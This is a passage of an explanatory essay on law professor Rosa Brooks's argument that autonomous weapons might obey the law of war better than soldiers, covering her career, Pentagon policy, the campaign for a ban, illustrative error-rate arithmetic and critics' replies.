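# Rosa Brooks on Autonomous Weapons and the Law of War

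## Rosa Brooks's career and the rules of war at issue

Rosa Brooks is an American law professor at Georgetown University who writes about war, the military and policing. In a 2015 column for the magazine *Foreign Policy*, "In Defense of Killer Robots", she asked whether machines that choose their own targets might follow the law of war better than soldiers, and whether using them might then become a duty. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties may use force once an armed conflict exists. It does not address who had the right to start the fighting.

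### From human rights work to the Pentagon

Brooks began her career in human rights. Her September 2014 CV (Brooks, 2014) lists consulting work for Human Rights Watch, the New York research and advocacy group, from 1995 to 2001, with field research in Uganda, Kenya, Jamaica and the United States. Some of the reports were unrelated to war, such as one on corporal punishment in Kenyan schools, but *The Scars of Death* (1997) was about children abducted by the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel force. In 1999 and 2000 she was a senior advisor in the State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights and Labor, where she worked on Kosovo, Nigeria and Sierra Leone, and in 2002 and 2003 she sat on the board of Amnesty International USA. She published a law review article on atrocity and duress in 2003, and her Georgetown courses have included one on atrocity law and another on law and social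 psychology. She had therefore worked on wartime atrocities for years before she compared soldiers with machines.

In April 2009 Brooks went to the Pentagon as counselor to Michèle Flournoy, the under secretary of defense for policy and the department's third-ranking civilian. Her CV dates both the end of that post and her Secretary of Defense Medal for Outstanding Public Service to June 2011. Other accounts date the end of the post to July, and Georgetown Law dates the medal to July as well.

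Brooks created and ran the Office for Rule of Law and International Humanitarian Policy, the part of the job most relevant to her later argument. Her CV describes it as the first office at its level in the Office of the Secretary of Defense to work directly on human rights, the rule of law and the law of armed conflict, and says she had a staff of 20. She announced the office by email on 4 June 2010, writing that the norms of humanitarian law were "important in their own right" and also essential to success in missions such as counterinsurgency. Judith McHale, a senior State Department official, forwarded the announcement two days later and told colleagues that her side was trying to find out "what, if anything, it means". The State Department later released the exchange as McHale's *New DoD Office for Rule of Law and International Humanitarian Policy* (2016). Brooks credits the office with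 projects including a Pentagon initiative on preventing mass atrocities and another on promoting the rule of law.

She has otherwise been at Georgetown for most of two decades. Georgetown Law's *Rosa Brooks*, a second biography on the university's website, lists her as a tenured professor there from 2006, but her CV gives July 2007 as the start date, after a year at the Open Society Institute, a foundation. She probably accepted the post and immediately went on leave. She now holds the Scott K. Ginsburg Chair in Law and Policy. She also wrote a weekly column for the *Los Angeles Times* from 2005 until she left for the Pentagon, and from July 2012 a column for *Foreign Policy* on war and the changing role of the military. The killer robots piece was part of the *Foreign Policy* column, where she also developed much of the thinking behind her 2016 book, *How Everything Became War and the Military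 Became Everything*.

Human Rights Watch, for which Brooks had once consulted, later coordinated the campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons, which she argued against. According to her CV, she served on the advisory committee of its Children's Rights Division from 2001 to 2009 and again from January 2012, and was still serving in September 2014. She was thus advising one division of Human Rights Watch while another was building the case for a ban. The committee had no say over arms policy, and there is no sign that she took part in the campaign. The overlap does show that people on both sides of the dispute had largely the same commitments. They wanted fewer civilian deaths and used the law of war as their standard, but disagreed about how autonomous weapons would affect it.

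### Three rules for an attack

Three rules are central to that disagreement. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions states them more fully than any other treaty. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but it broadly accepts the three rules as binding custom.

Suppose a company of soldiers is taking fire from a mortar that an enemy crew has set up in a walled yard at the edge of a village. A family lives in the house that shares the wall, and there is a bakery across the lane. The company commander can call in a large bomb or a small guided missile, or send a squad around on foot.

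**Distinction** is the rule that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. They may target the crew and the mortar but not the family or the bakery, even if frightening the village would be useful. The rule is harder to apply when a person's status is unclear. A man in ordinary clothes who carries mortar shells into the yard is taking a direct part in the fighting and loses his protection for as long as he does so, while a man who carries bread there very likely keeps his. The two may look much alike from the air, and the protocol requires an attacker who is in doubt to treat a person as a civilian.

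A bomb aimed at the mortar may also destroy the house. **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain. Civilian deaths do not by themselves make an attack unlawful. The commander has to weigh the probable deaths in the house against the value of silencing the mortar now, and the law gives no formula for comparing them. The gain is large if the mortar is about to pin down two hundred soldiers in the open. If it has fired twice in a week and hit nothing, the gain is small, and almost anyone would consider it excessive to kill a family to destroy it. A court would judge the attack by what a reasonable commander would have expected from the information available at the time, so a strike that goes unforeseeably wrong can still be lawful, and a reckless one can be a violation even if it hurts nobody.

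**Precautions in attack** adds a duty to take feasible steps to spare civilians, even when the strike would pass the first two tests. The commander should check again that the mortar is still in the yard. If an hour's delay would let the family leave, and the company can wait that long, the commander should delay the strike. If children run into the yard while the missile crew is preparing to fire, the crew should hold fire. The commander should also choose the small missile over the bomb if it would do the job as well with less danger to the house.

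That last point matters because it leaves room for Brooks's suggestion that armies might one day be obliged to use machines. The rule is limited, though, by the word "feasible", which means practicable in the circumstances, including military needs. An army that does not own a precise weapon does not break the rule by failing to use one.

None of the three rules mentions autonomy or requires a human to pull the trigger, and they apply equally to attacks with bayonets and attacks with robots. But they presuppose someone who can expect, weigh and verify, and much of the later argument is about whether a machine can do any of these things, or whether a commander can do them far enough in advance.

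### Drones and autonomous weapons

For the purposes of Brooks's work, a drone is an aircraft flown remotely by a person who decides when to fire. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The two can look identical from the ground. In the mortar example, a drone pilot watches the yard through a camera, recognises the mortar and fires. A commander using an autonomous weapon would send it to search the edge of the village for mortars. Its sensors and software would classify an object as a mortar and determine when to strike it, and the commander might never see the yard.

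Governments have not agreed on an international legal definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress. The Pentagon has had its own definition since 21 November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by a person, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). "Engage" here means attack.

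Under the definition, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on the person's role in targeting, not on what the weapon is made of. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande make this point in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. New software could turn a drone into an autonomous weapon overnight.

On 25 January 2023 the Pentagon replaced the 2012 text with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which keeps the old number and the core of the definition. The 2023 definitions, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) covers, also distinguish semi-autonomous weapons from operator-supervised ones. An operator picks the target for a semi-autonomous weapon, which then finds its own way there, as many homing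 missiles do. An operator-supervised weapon picks its own targets while a person watches and can stop it. Some ships carry guns of this sort against incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for a sailor to approve each shot. The Pentagon counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous even though a person can stop them. In July 2026 Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, complained that writers routinely conflate these terms.

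The directive allows the armed forces to develop and use autonomous weapons, subject to review, testing and existing law. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version explains what an appropriate level is or who decides. It also noted that the 2023 provision replaces "shall", which signals a legal obligation, with "will". The criticism of the vague standard seems fair, and it also applies to the Senate's defense bill. According to *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a 2026 article from the Washington news outlet NOTUS, the bill would forbid planning attacks with AI unless there are appropriate levels of human judgment, but it does not define those levels.

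In the same article, a Pentagon official says the directive maintains that a human operator has always been "in the loop" with autonomous capabilities. If that means a person approves each attack, it is hard to reconcile with the definition, which is meant to cover weapons that attack without further intervention. A person may be in the loop in the looser sense of having designed, tested and launched the weapon. Campaigners want a stricter standard, meaningful human control, under which a person must exercise real judgment over each attack.

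The wording may have changed again. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to issue an updated directive within 90 days (by early September) and to review it every year after that. Just Security still described the update as pending in July. Bondar and Mande wanted the new version to cover software that assigns targets to many weapons at once, arguing that such software makes the decision even when a separate missile does the killing. Brooks's column predates this problem, since in 2015 "killer robot" usually meant a single machine armed with a gun or a missile.

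Bondar and Mande report that drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and that one strike with a small drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who makes the decision to attack. Their paper is inconsistent about full autonomy. They write in one place that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does the whole job by itself, though Russia's V2U comes closest, but later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The safest reading is that automatic target recognition and navigation are in routine use, while the adoption of machines that choose whom or what to attack is uneven.

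### The campaign for a ban

Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots* in November 2012, the same week that the Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons. They used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean machines that select targets and fire with no human input, as well as machines whose supervisor has so little chance to intervene that the supervision is nominal. They called on governments to prohibit the development, production and use of such weapons through a binding treaty and national laws, and to start reviewing the relevant technology early in its development.

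In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations, coordinated by Human Rights Watch, launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. The campaign demanded a comprehensive and pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. The ban would not cover remotely piloted drones, because a person still decides when a drone fires. On 23 April Brooks testified to a Senate subcommittee about the use of such drones for targeted killing, the planned killing of chosen individuals by a state.

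The contentious part of the proposed ban was that it would be pre-emptive. The campaigners wanted a treaty before armies had bought the weapons and become reluctant to give them up. They had a precedent in the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers, which governments adopted before anyone had used such lasers widely in war. But a pre-emptive ban has to rest either on a forecast of what the machines will be unable to do or on a belief that they should not kill even if they can do it well. Brooks disputed the forecast. By the time her column appeared, governments had met twice in Geneva for informal talks on autonomous weapons, under the UN convention that restricts particular conventional weapons, but had not agreed on a treaty.

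## The argument that machines could obey the law of war better than soldiers

Brooks raised the idea two years before her column, at the June 2013 annual conference of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, where she compared weapons with self-driving cars. In *What is a weapon?*, a post on his *Foreign Policy* blog, Thomas Ricks quotes her as saying that "robocars" drive better than people "because we have limited attention spans". She then asked what would follow if drones, by which she meant future autonomous aircraft that would decide for themselves when to fire, also made fewer mistakes than people. *Rosa's Dystopia* (2013), a CNAS reply from later that month, reports that she asked how anyone could morally justify not using such machines if they judge better than people when to kill. The reply conceded that she might be right about the judgments but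 argued that the wider moral harm of relying on these machines would outweigh the tactical gain.

The comparison with cars has some merit, since drivers, like sentries, have lapses of attention, and a computer does not get tired. But regulators can count crashes per mile, everyone agrees on what a crash is, and few other road users try to fool the car. Enemy soldiers, by contrast, hide, dress as civilians and study a weapon for patterns in its behavior that they can exploit.

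The comparison also depends on what the machine replaces. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* revives the comparison with an artillery shell in place of the soldier. It is a 2026 interview with Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09. In the subtitle, ChinaTalk asks whether a human driver is to Waymo, the robotaxi company, as an artillery shell is to a "warbot". An artillery shell has no judgment once it leaves the gun, so it is a much easier standard for a machine to beat than an attentive soldier.

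### The column of May 2015

Brooks's column *In Defense of Killer Robots* (*Foreign Policy*, 2015) is available in full only to subscribers. The think tank New America posted an extract, which contains the two objections she takes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The fullest freely available account of the rest is a blog post, also titled *In Defense of Killer Robots*, by Amelie Theussen, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Southern Denmark.

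The campaign's first objection is that killer robots might be unable to tell combatants from civilians, as the rule of distinction requires. Its second is that letting machines make life-or-death decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line" and jeopardises human dignity. Evidence about performance could in principle settle the first objection but not the second, because someone who thinks a machine must never decide to kill will object however well it performs.

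Brooks notes that the feared weapons had not yet arrived and that even the most advanced weapons "still require humans in the loop". That was a slight overstatement even in 2015. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, had already pointed out that US forces had for years operated Aegis at sea and Patriot on land, two missile defences that can pick their own targets under an operator's supervision. Her remark was more accurate for weapons that seek out and attack people.

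Brooks then turns to soldiers. In Theussen's summary, she is concerned less with cruelty than with the limits of human thinking: people panic, overlook important details and can process only a fraction of the information in front of them. Ray Ramos (2026) describes such conditions in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009 his Ranger platoon was twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, after landing on a high ridgeline in the dark. Yet Ramos uses his experience to argue for human judgment, so a soldier can evidently accept Brooks's account of human error and still reject her conclusion.

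Brooks writes that computers are "excellent in crisis and combat situations". They can process vast amounts of information and quickly apply the appropriate rule, and she predicts that they will be "far better than human beings at complying with international humanitarian law". She then asks whether there might be "a legal and ethical obligation to use 'killer robots'" in place of "killer humans" if machines prove better at applying the law.

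Brooks states her prediction about computers without qualification, but she opens her question with a hedge, "if it turns out, as it may". The question depends only on the hedged claim, which is easier to defend.

Spelled out, an argument for answering yes needs six premises:

1. Armies will be able to build autonomous weapons. This is a prediction, and it has largely come true.
2. Soldiers in combat often misapply the law of war because they panic, miss details and cannot take in enough information. This is a factual claim about people, and few soldiers would dispute it.
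3. Machines will apply the same rules with fewer errors. This is a prediction.
4. Fewer errors per attack will mean fewer people unlawfully killed or injured overall. This is also a prediction, though it can pass for a restatement of premise 3.
5. Anyone who can choose between two ways of fighting ought to choose the one that leads to fewer unlawful deaths and injuries. This is a moral claim.
6. The law of war already requires that choice. This is a legal claim.

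The first five premises imply an ethical obligation to use the machines, and the sixth adds a legal one. A person could reject the obligation and still oppose a ban, because the possibility that premise 3 will come true somewhere is enough reason to oppose one.

Premise 3 requires only that the machine do better than people, and at least some of the critics accept a similar standard. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an academic group on the campaign's side, grants in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* that a reasonable reading of distinction cannot demand "absolute perfection of machines", since humans are incapable of it.

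### Arkin's and Wittes's versions

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, had been making a similar case for years, most fully in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. His robot design included an "ethical governor", software that would check each proposed attack against the law of war and the rules of engagement and block any that failed. He argued that a robot could hold its fire for longer than a soldier because it has no life to protect, and that it would feel neither fear nor a wish for revenge. He also cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

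Arkin gave more weight than Brooks's list does to soldiers who knowingly break the rules. He was also more cautious about timing. He opposed a permanent ban but supported a moratorium until machines could meet the standard.

*Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans* (2012) is a reply to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) by Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the legal website Lawfare. Wittes called himself "entirely agnostic" about whether machines would protect civilians better, but he put the burden of proof on supporters of a total ban. He argued that such a ban makes sense only if human involvement is preferable in every application. If machines would do better in even a narrow set of applications, the ban would "lock in" more civilian harm than the technology makes necessary.

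He then gave possible examples of that narrow set. An undersea weapon that hunts enemy military submarines would put almost no civilians at risk, because hardly any civilian vessels resemble one. A missile defence system might protect a city better if no human slowed it down. In a war between states, a battlefield robot might pick out uniformed soldiers advancing on a front line. He assumed for the sake of argument that a machine would never cope with a harder case from *Losing Humanity*, in which a frightened mother runs after children playing with toy guns near a soldier.

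Wittes's third candidate is weaker than the others. He supported it with a video of a factory robot that sorts coloured pills faster and more accurately than any person. But a pill's colour is fixed, while a soldier in uniform can stop being a lawful target by dropping his rifle and putting up his hands. The submarine example is stronger, though it does not defeat the case for a ban. Governments sometimes prohibit a whole class of weapon, including its harmless uses, because a simple rule is easier to enforce than one with exceptions.

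Wittes also anticipated Brooks's question about a duty. He wrote that people might one day regard "mere human judgment" in some military applications as guaranteeing an unacceptable level of violence against civilians. Brooks's column adds a firm prediction and gives the duty more prominence. Legal scholars have continued the argument since. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Kevin Jon Heller (2023) observes that nearly every critique of these weapons rests on their not being human. He challenges such critiques, including the claim that machines can never comply with the law because they lack understanding and compassion.

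### What a count of errors can hide

An average can look good even when one group fares badly. Suppose an army faces 100 encounters. In 90, there is a clear military target, such as a mortar or an armed soldier in uniform, and an error means hitting something or someone else. In the other 10, an enemy soldier is trying to surrender, and an error means shooting him, which the law of war forbids.

| | Clear targets (90) | People surrendering (10) | All encounters (100) |
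|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' errors | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Machine's errors | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The machine makes 6 errors and the soldiers make 10, so premise 3 is true of the machine. But a person who tries to surrender has a 10 percent chance of being shot by the soldiers and a 50 percent chance of being shot by the machine. This pattern is plausible, whatever the exact figures, because tanks look much alike and developers can collect thousands of pictures of them. People surrender in many different ways, sometimes while wounded or half hidden, and enemies occasionally fake it.

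The overall result also depends on how common each kind of case is. Let *s* be the share of encounters in which someone is surrendering. The soldiers err 10 percent of the time whatever *s* is. The machine's error rate is (1 − *s*)/90 + *s*/2, which passes 10 percent once *s* exceeds 2/11, about 18 percent. In the last days of a siege, when whole units may be giving up, the same machine could make more errors overall than the soldiers.

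If commanders could tell in advance which kind of encounter to expect, they could send the machine to the clear targets and soldiers to the rest, and make only 2 errors in 100. Wittes recommended something like this when he proposed using automation only where it does better than people. This approach would work well for submarines but less well on land, where a clear target may surrender within seconds of the machine's launch.

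Premise 4 can fail even when premise 3 holds. Schmitt and Thurnher expect greater autonomy to reduce the number of people needed to operate a weapon, and they cite an estimate that a single Predator drone takes at least 55. If attacks need fewer people, armies will probably launch more of them. If the army in the example launched 200 attacks instead of 100, with the same mix of cases, the machine would make 12 errors, compared with the soldiers' 10.

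The count also leaves out mercy. Yuval Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, stresses that the law of war permits force against legitimate targets but does not require it. Sparing a terrified conscript who could lawfully be shot does not count as avoiding an error, so the table gives a soldier no credit for it and does not penalize a machine that shoots. Brooks had seen the danger of treating legal permission as a reason to act. At the 2013 conference where she made the remark about cars, she said, "Because we can lawfully do almost anything, we do almost everything."

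Measuring an error rate also requires knowing the right answers. Brooks raised a serious difficulty with this in a September 2016 talk on her book (Open Society Foundations, *How Everything Became War and the Military Became Everything*, 2016). She said the law's protections are excellent "if we all agree who's a civilian", but she thought that question had become almost indeterminate in conflicts with terrorist groups. One example was a Russian engineer whom the Islamic State pays to maintain captured Syrian oil fields. She was not discussing autonomous weapons, but the same problem applies to them. A machine could classify the engineer quickly and consistently, but there would still be no agreed answer to check it against. Her 2015 argument therefore applies less well to the wars the United States was mostly fighting when she wrote it than to tanks, submarines and uniformed armies.

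### Two attacks in Ukraine

Brooks's remark about humans in the loop is now out of date, because autonomous weapons have killed people. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes a 2024 attack in which ten autonomous drones came down on a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people to die this way. AI identified the targets, according to the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", he said of the zone chosen for an attack.

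This is poor evidence for premise 3. If an attack kills everything in the area, its lawfulness depends mainly on whether the person who chose the area was right that it held no civilians. The drones may have recognised soldiers well, but Kokhanovskyy was boasting of their thoroughness. A soldier in that field who wanted to surrender would have had little chance of doing so.

Luke Moffett (2026) reports in *Faster, not wiser* that in the second attack, on 6 July 2026, a group of Russian drones flew into Zaporizhzhia beyond their operators' control. Their developers had trained them to find fuel canisters, and there were some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded close to three people running for shelter, killing Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. Moffett calls it the first reported use of such weapons against civilians.

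The drone made a navigation error rather than mistaking a person for a canister. Moffett adds that treating all fuel canisters as targets is likely a war crime. On that view, a drone that flew perfectly and hit its canister might still have carried out an unlawful attack, because of what people had told it to look for. Brooks compares soldiers who are trying to follow the law with machines designed to follow it. But a machine that follows orders more accurately than a soldier will also follow unlawful orders more accurately, and it will not refuse them.

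These two attacks are not enough to judge the drones' error rate. That would require knowing how many similar drones flew, how many hit the right targets, and roughly how soldiers or remote pilots would have done against the same targets. The attacks do show that these weapons can kill the wrong people, but Brooks never denied that.

### Does the law ever require the better weapon?

Existing law sometimes imposes a duty close to the one Brooks has in mind. The closest rule is the First Additional Protocol's on precautions in attack, which covers the choice of weapon. Precision-guided bombs offer the nearest precedent. A manual on air and missile warfare, which a group of experts convened by Harvard completed in 2009, recognises no general obligation to use them, but it accepts that in some situations an attacker cannot meet the duty to limit civilian harm without them. The same reasoning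 should apply to autonomous weapons. In the earlier example, a company commander faces an enemy mortar in a walled yard with a family next door. If the commander has both a remotely piloted missile and an autonomous one, can spare either, and has good test results from similar villages in which the autonomous missile hit neighbouring houses half as often, the remotely piloted missile would be hard to justify. Without such results, the commander would have no sound basis for preferring the autonomous missile, and the duty to use it would not arise.

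Even so, the duty is narrow. It applies to one attack at a time, and an army need not use weapons it does not own. Governments therefore do not have to develop autonomous weapons or, as a general policy, use them "in lieu of" human soldiers.

Some lawyers would take this argument further. An article on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) discusses whether the law demands the "best humanly possible" application of its rules or the "best possible". Under the first reading, people must keep making the decisions, even though they make errors. Under the second, according to the article, governments should be encouraging the development of autonomous weapons if these would protect people better in at least some circumstances. But the treaty uses the word "feasible", which doesn't reserve the decision for humans or demand the best weapon anyone could invent.

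The invented figures about surrender show a further limit. The precautions rule covers harm to civilians, while a separate article of the protocol prohibits attacks on enemy soldiers who are surrendering. That prohibition is absolute, so an army cannot offset breaches of it by sparing more civilians elsewhere. A machine that halved civilian deaths but shot half of the people who tried to surrender would do better than soldiers under the precautions rule, but a commander still could not lawfully send it where surrenders were likely.

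At present, the law may instead prohibit using autonomous weapons. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026), a blog post about the AI company Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its products in autonomous weapons, argues that such weapons would currently do so little to minimise civilian casualties that using them would likely violate international law. That claim is too broad to cover Wittes's submarine hunter, but it is a reasonable presumption for weapons used in a town. It also rests on the same comparison as Brooks's argument, so better machines could reverse its conclusion.

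The ethical obligation could go further than the legal one, because a government that knew how to build a weapon that would kill fewer bystanders would have a moral reason to build it even if no treaty required it. But armies also want autonomy for other reasons. Schmitt and Thurnher give three reasons to expect the United States to take people out of targeting decisions: remote control needs large crews, an enemy can jam the link to the operator, and humans may be too slow for future combat. Sparing civilians is not one of the three, though they say elsewhere that a ban could forfeit weapons that would reduce civilian harm. Premise 3 is a prediction about what armies will build as well as what computers can do, and an army that buys autonomy for speed and resistance to jamming may never pay to make its machines good at recognising a surrender.

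## How campaigners for a ban answer the argument

One of the earliest replies to Brooks came from a US Marine Corps lieutenant named Mills, writing in a personal capacity. His CNAS piece, *Rosa's Dystopia*, responded to a remark she made at a 2013 conference. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots lists it on its website. Mills conceded most of what Brooks had said about performance, but he expected wars to become easier to start and enemies to turn on American civilians.

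Other campaigners have answered similar arguments from other people. Mark Gubrud, a physicist, wrote ICRAC's *Foust's case for killer robots engaged* in 2013, after the *Foreign Policy* blogger Joshua Foust suggested that machines might make the decision to kill better than people do. *Making the Case* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic, rebuts 16 contentions from defenders of autonomous weapons. Campaigners dispute that machines will make fewer errors than people, but some of their objections would hold even if machines did, and those are harder for Brooks to answer.

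### Judgment and compassion

An attacker often has to judge intention from tone of voice, facial expression or posture to tell a fighter from a civilian or a surrendering soldier. Human Rights Watch argues that people can do this because they identify with other people, and that programmers, who must write a machine's instructions in advance, cannot reproduce the ability.

Proportionality adds a problem of timing. Suppose the commander in the mortar example launches an autonomous missile after weighing the danger to the family next door against the value of destroying the mortar. By the time the missile finds the mortar, six children have come to play by the wall. Unless the missile can redo the assessment, nobody will have considered the danger to them. Human Rights Watch doubts that any machine could do this, because the legal standard is what a reasonable commander would do, which is partly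 an ethical judgment.

Heller replies that the law of war requires much less human understanding than the critics assume. Where it does, he thinks they compare the machine with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and keeps fear and anger out of the decision. He cites decades of psychological research on how far real people in danger fall short of this, which is better evidence for Brooks's second premise than Brooks herself offers.

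The forecast about programming has held up poorly, because developers now train recognition software on examples and don't have to write a rule for every case. But a drone that can recognise a fuel canister is still far from being able to read a frightened man's posture through smoke. The timing problem remains however good the software is at recognising things, though a commander can reduce it by letting the missile search for two minutes instead of two hours.

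Wittes had suggested confining autonomous weapons to places where they do well, such as the deep sea. Human Rights Watch answers that armies rarely keep a weapon to the setting its defenders describe. Defenders of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, used to say that an army could lawfully fire them at a lone target in the desert. Armies then used them in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. The Mark 46 torpedo, which Heller's article discusses for another purpose, is a counterexample. It has hunted for any submarine within its range since the early 1960s and has stayed at sea. But cluster munitions are the closer parallel, because a torpedo is no use on land, while an army can load the same recognition software into a drone over a desert or a town.

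Some critics add that machines lack the compassion that restrains soldiers. Heller answers that a soldier can obey the law without compassion, that stress and anger do more harm in combat than compassion does good, and that compassion sometimes leads to bad outcomes. The second point is an empirical claim that depends on how often each emotion determines what a soldier does, which probably varies a good deal between armies.

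### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, held that a machine "without morality or mortality" cannot do justice to the decision to kill, even if it is more accurate than a person. He thought a person must make that decision afresh each time. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves because they violate the respect soldiers owe to their enemies' humanity.

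Heller thinks such arguments treat the machine as a person. He says an autonomous weapon carries out targeting rules that people gave it and decides nothing itself, so when it kills someone, a human has decided to kill. He points out that Sparrow himself allows that one might see a robot as a tool with which one person tries to kill another, "albeit an indeterminate other".

The ICRC's version of the objection avoids this reply. It accepts that a human launched the weapon, but argues that the human has no specific intention for each attack because they do not know which target the weapon will hit, where, or when. Heller answers that people using older weapons and tactics often lacked this knowledge too. The crew that drops a Mark 46 torpedo does not know which submarine it will find. Soldiers who lay down barrage fire aim at an area, and those who fire on a suspected position to make the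 enemy move or shoot back may not know whether anyone is there.

These examples show that the ICRC's test would condemn a lot of ordinary warfare, but not that ordinary warfare is respectful. A campaigner could accept that much of it fails the test. Anti-personnel mines are a more awkward comparison for both sides. A mine also carries out the intention of whoever laid it, yet most governments have banned mines. They did so mainly because a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child. That objection is about errors, and it would no longer apply to autonomous weapons if Brooks's prediction came true.

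Heller's own account also has a gap, because it works best when people can state the rule they gave the machine. If developers have trained a weapon on thousands of images, they may not know what it has learned to pick out. Whoever launches it has still decided to kill, but it is doubtful that a human decided to kill a particular victim.

### Who answers for a wrongful killing

A crime generally requires an act and a guilty state of mind, and a machine can supply only the act. Human Rights Watch therefore argues that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap, in which nobody could be held responsible for an unlawful killing. The commander did not order the killing and may have been unable to foresee it. The law holds commanders responsible when they knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it, but a robot cannot commit a crime. Civil suits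 would also be unlikely to succeed, because immunity protects governments and often their contractors. A fund could pay victims without proof of fault, but nobody would be held responsible for the killing.

Heller considers the accountability gap significantly overstated and sees no significant difference here between soldiers and autonomous weapons. Much depends on whether the weapon is treated as a soldier or as a rifle. Human Rights Watch treats it as a soldier, finds that it cannot be guilty, and looks for someone higher up to hold responsible. If the weapon is only a tool, a commander who launches it into a village knowing that it often hits the wrong house is reckless in the ordinary sense. On that view, the people who chose fuel canisters as the target in Zaporizhzhia would be responsible for that choice, whatever the drone did afterwards.

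The law already leaves a gap for unforeseeable failures when people do the fighting, because a soldier who makes an honest and reasonable mistake has usually committed no crime. But Gubrud, in his ICRAC post, doubts that commanders will be as careful as the Pentagon's rules require, and asks whether the weapons will become a way to evade responsibility. He expects investigators would typically find that the software had encountered a condition nobody anticipated. When responsibility is divided among a programmer, a tester and a commander, all three might escape conviction for carelessness that would convict a single soldier.

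Some defenders think it would be a mistake to give up a reduction in deaths so that there is always someone to punish. That position is reasonable if the reduction is real, and more so if courts seldom punish soldiers' errors, because little accountability would then be lost. Human Rights Watch replies that accountability also deters future violations, so preserving accountability and reducing deaths are not fully separate goals.

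### Wars that cost no soldiers

In the CNAS reply, Mills thought the American public was already too sheltered from its wars and expected it to give even less attention to one in which the only casualties were "expensive erector sets that shoot". Leaders would then choose war more often, an objection that does not depend on doubts about the machines.

In the invented army from the previous section, the machines' lower error rate no longer helped once the number of attacks doubled, and a government might well double its attacks if none of its soldiers would die in them. The advantage disappears at about 167 machine attacks for every 100 by soldiers, an increase of two thirds. If the machines erred once in 100 attacks, the number would have to rise tenfold.

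This arithmetic assumes that the war would have happened anyway. If fear of losing soldiers would have kept the government out, the machines should be compared with no attacks at all, and even excellent machines would do worse than that. The count also leaves out people the machines kill lawfully. But a government that stays out of a war for fear of casualties may be allowing a massacre to continue, and Brooks, who worked on preventing mass atrocities, would have reason to count those deaths too.

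Heller calls the claim that autonomous weapons make war easier to choose the most persuasive objection to them, and says its supporters understate it. Voters dislike wars that kill many foreign civilians, as well as wars that kill their own soldiers, so a weapon that spared both would remove two restraints. The more fully Brooks's prediction comes true, the stronger the objection becomes. Heller replies that the objection is really to modern warfare, since most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. He also endorses the philosopher Bradley Jay Strawser's principle that it is wrong to order people to take unnecessary lethal risks in a just cause. It does seem perverse to keep soldiers in danger to discourage politicians from going to war. But Heller's first reply is weak, because the fact that bombers and missiles already made war easier to choose is a poor reason to make it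 easier still.

Mills's other prediction, that enemies unable to kill American soldiers would attack American families, is weaker. He concedes that enemies already do this to some extent. He also assumes that the force consists only of machines and that an enemy gains nothing by destroying them, but a country can lose a war by running out of equipment. Gubrud worries about a crisis in which the opposing armed forces are run by software too complex for anyone to understand. Perfect obedience to the law of war would not prevent that, because the law of war does not govern who starts the fighting.

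### If Brooks is right about errors

In a November 2025 article, Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that machines may follow the law of war as well as soldiers or better. They also set aside accountability, and ask what case against autonomous weapons remains without these usual objections.

Shany and Shereshevsky begin with points that favour Brooks. The law of war is pragmatic. It binds the aggressor and the victim equally, because rules that favoured the just side would collapse and more people would suffer. Anyone who reads the law pragmatically has reason to welcome a weapon that harms fewer people, whether a person or a machine selects its targets. Shany and Shereshevsky also find the common dignity arguments incomplete because, much as Heller argues, it is unclear how a soldier's decision to fire differs from the decision of the people who programmed and launched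 a machine.

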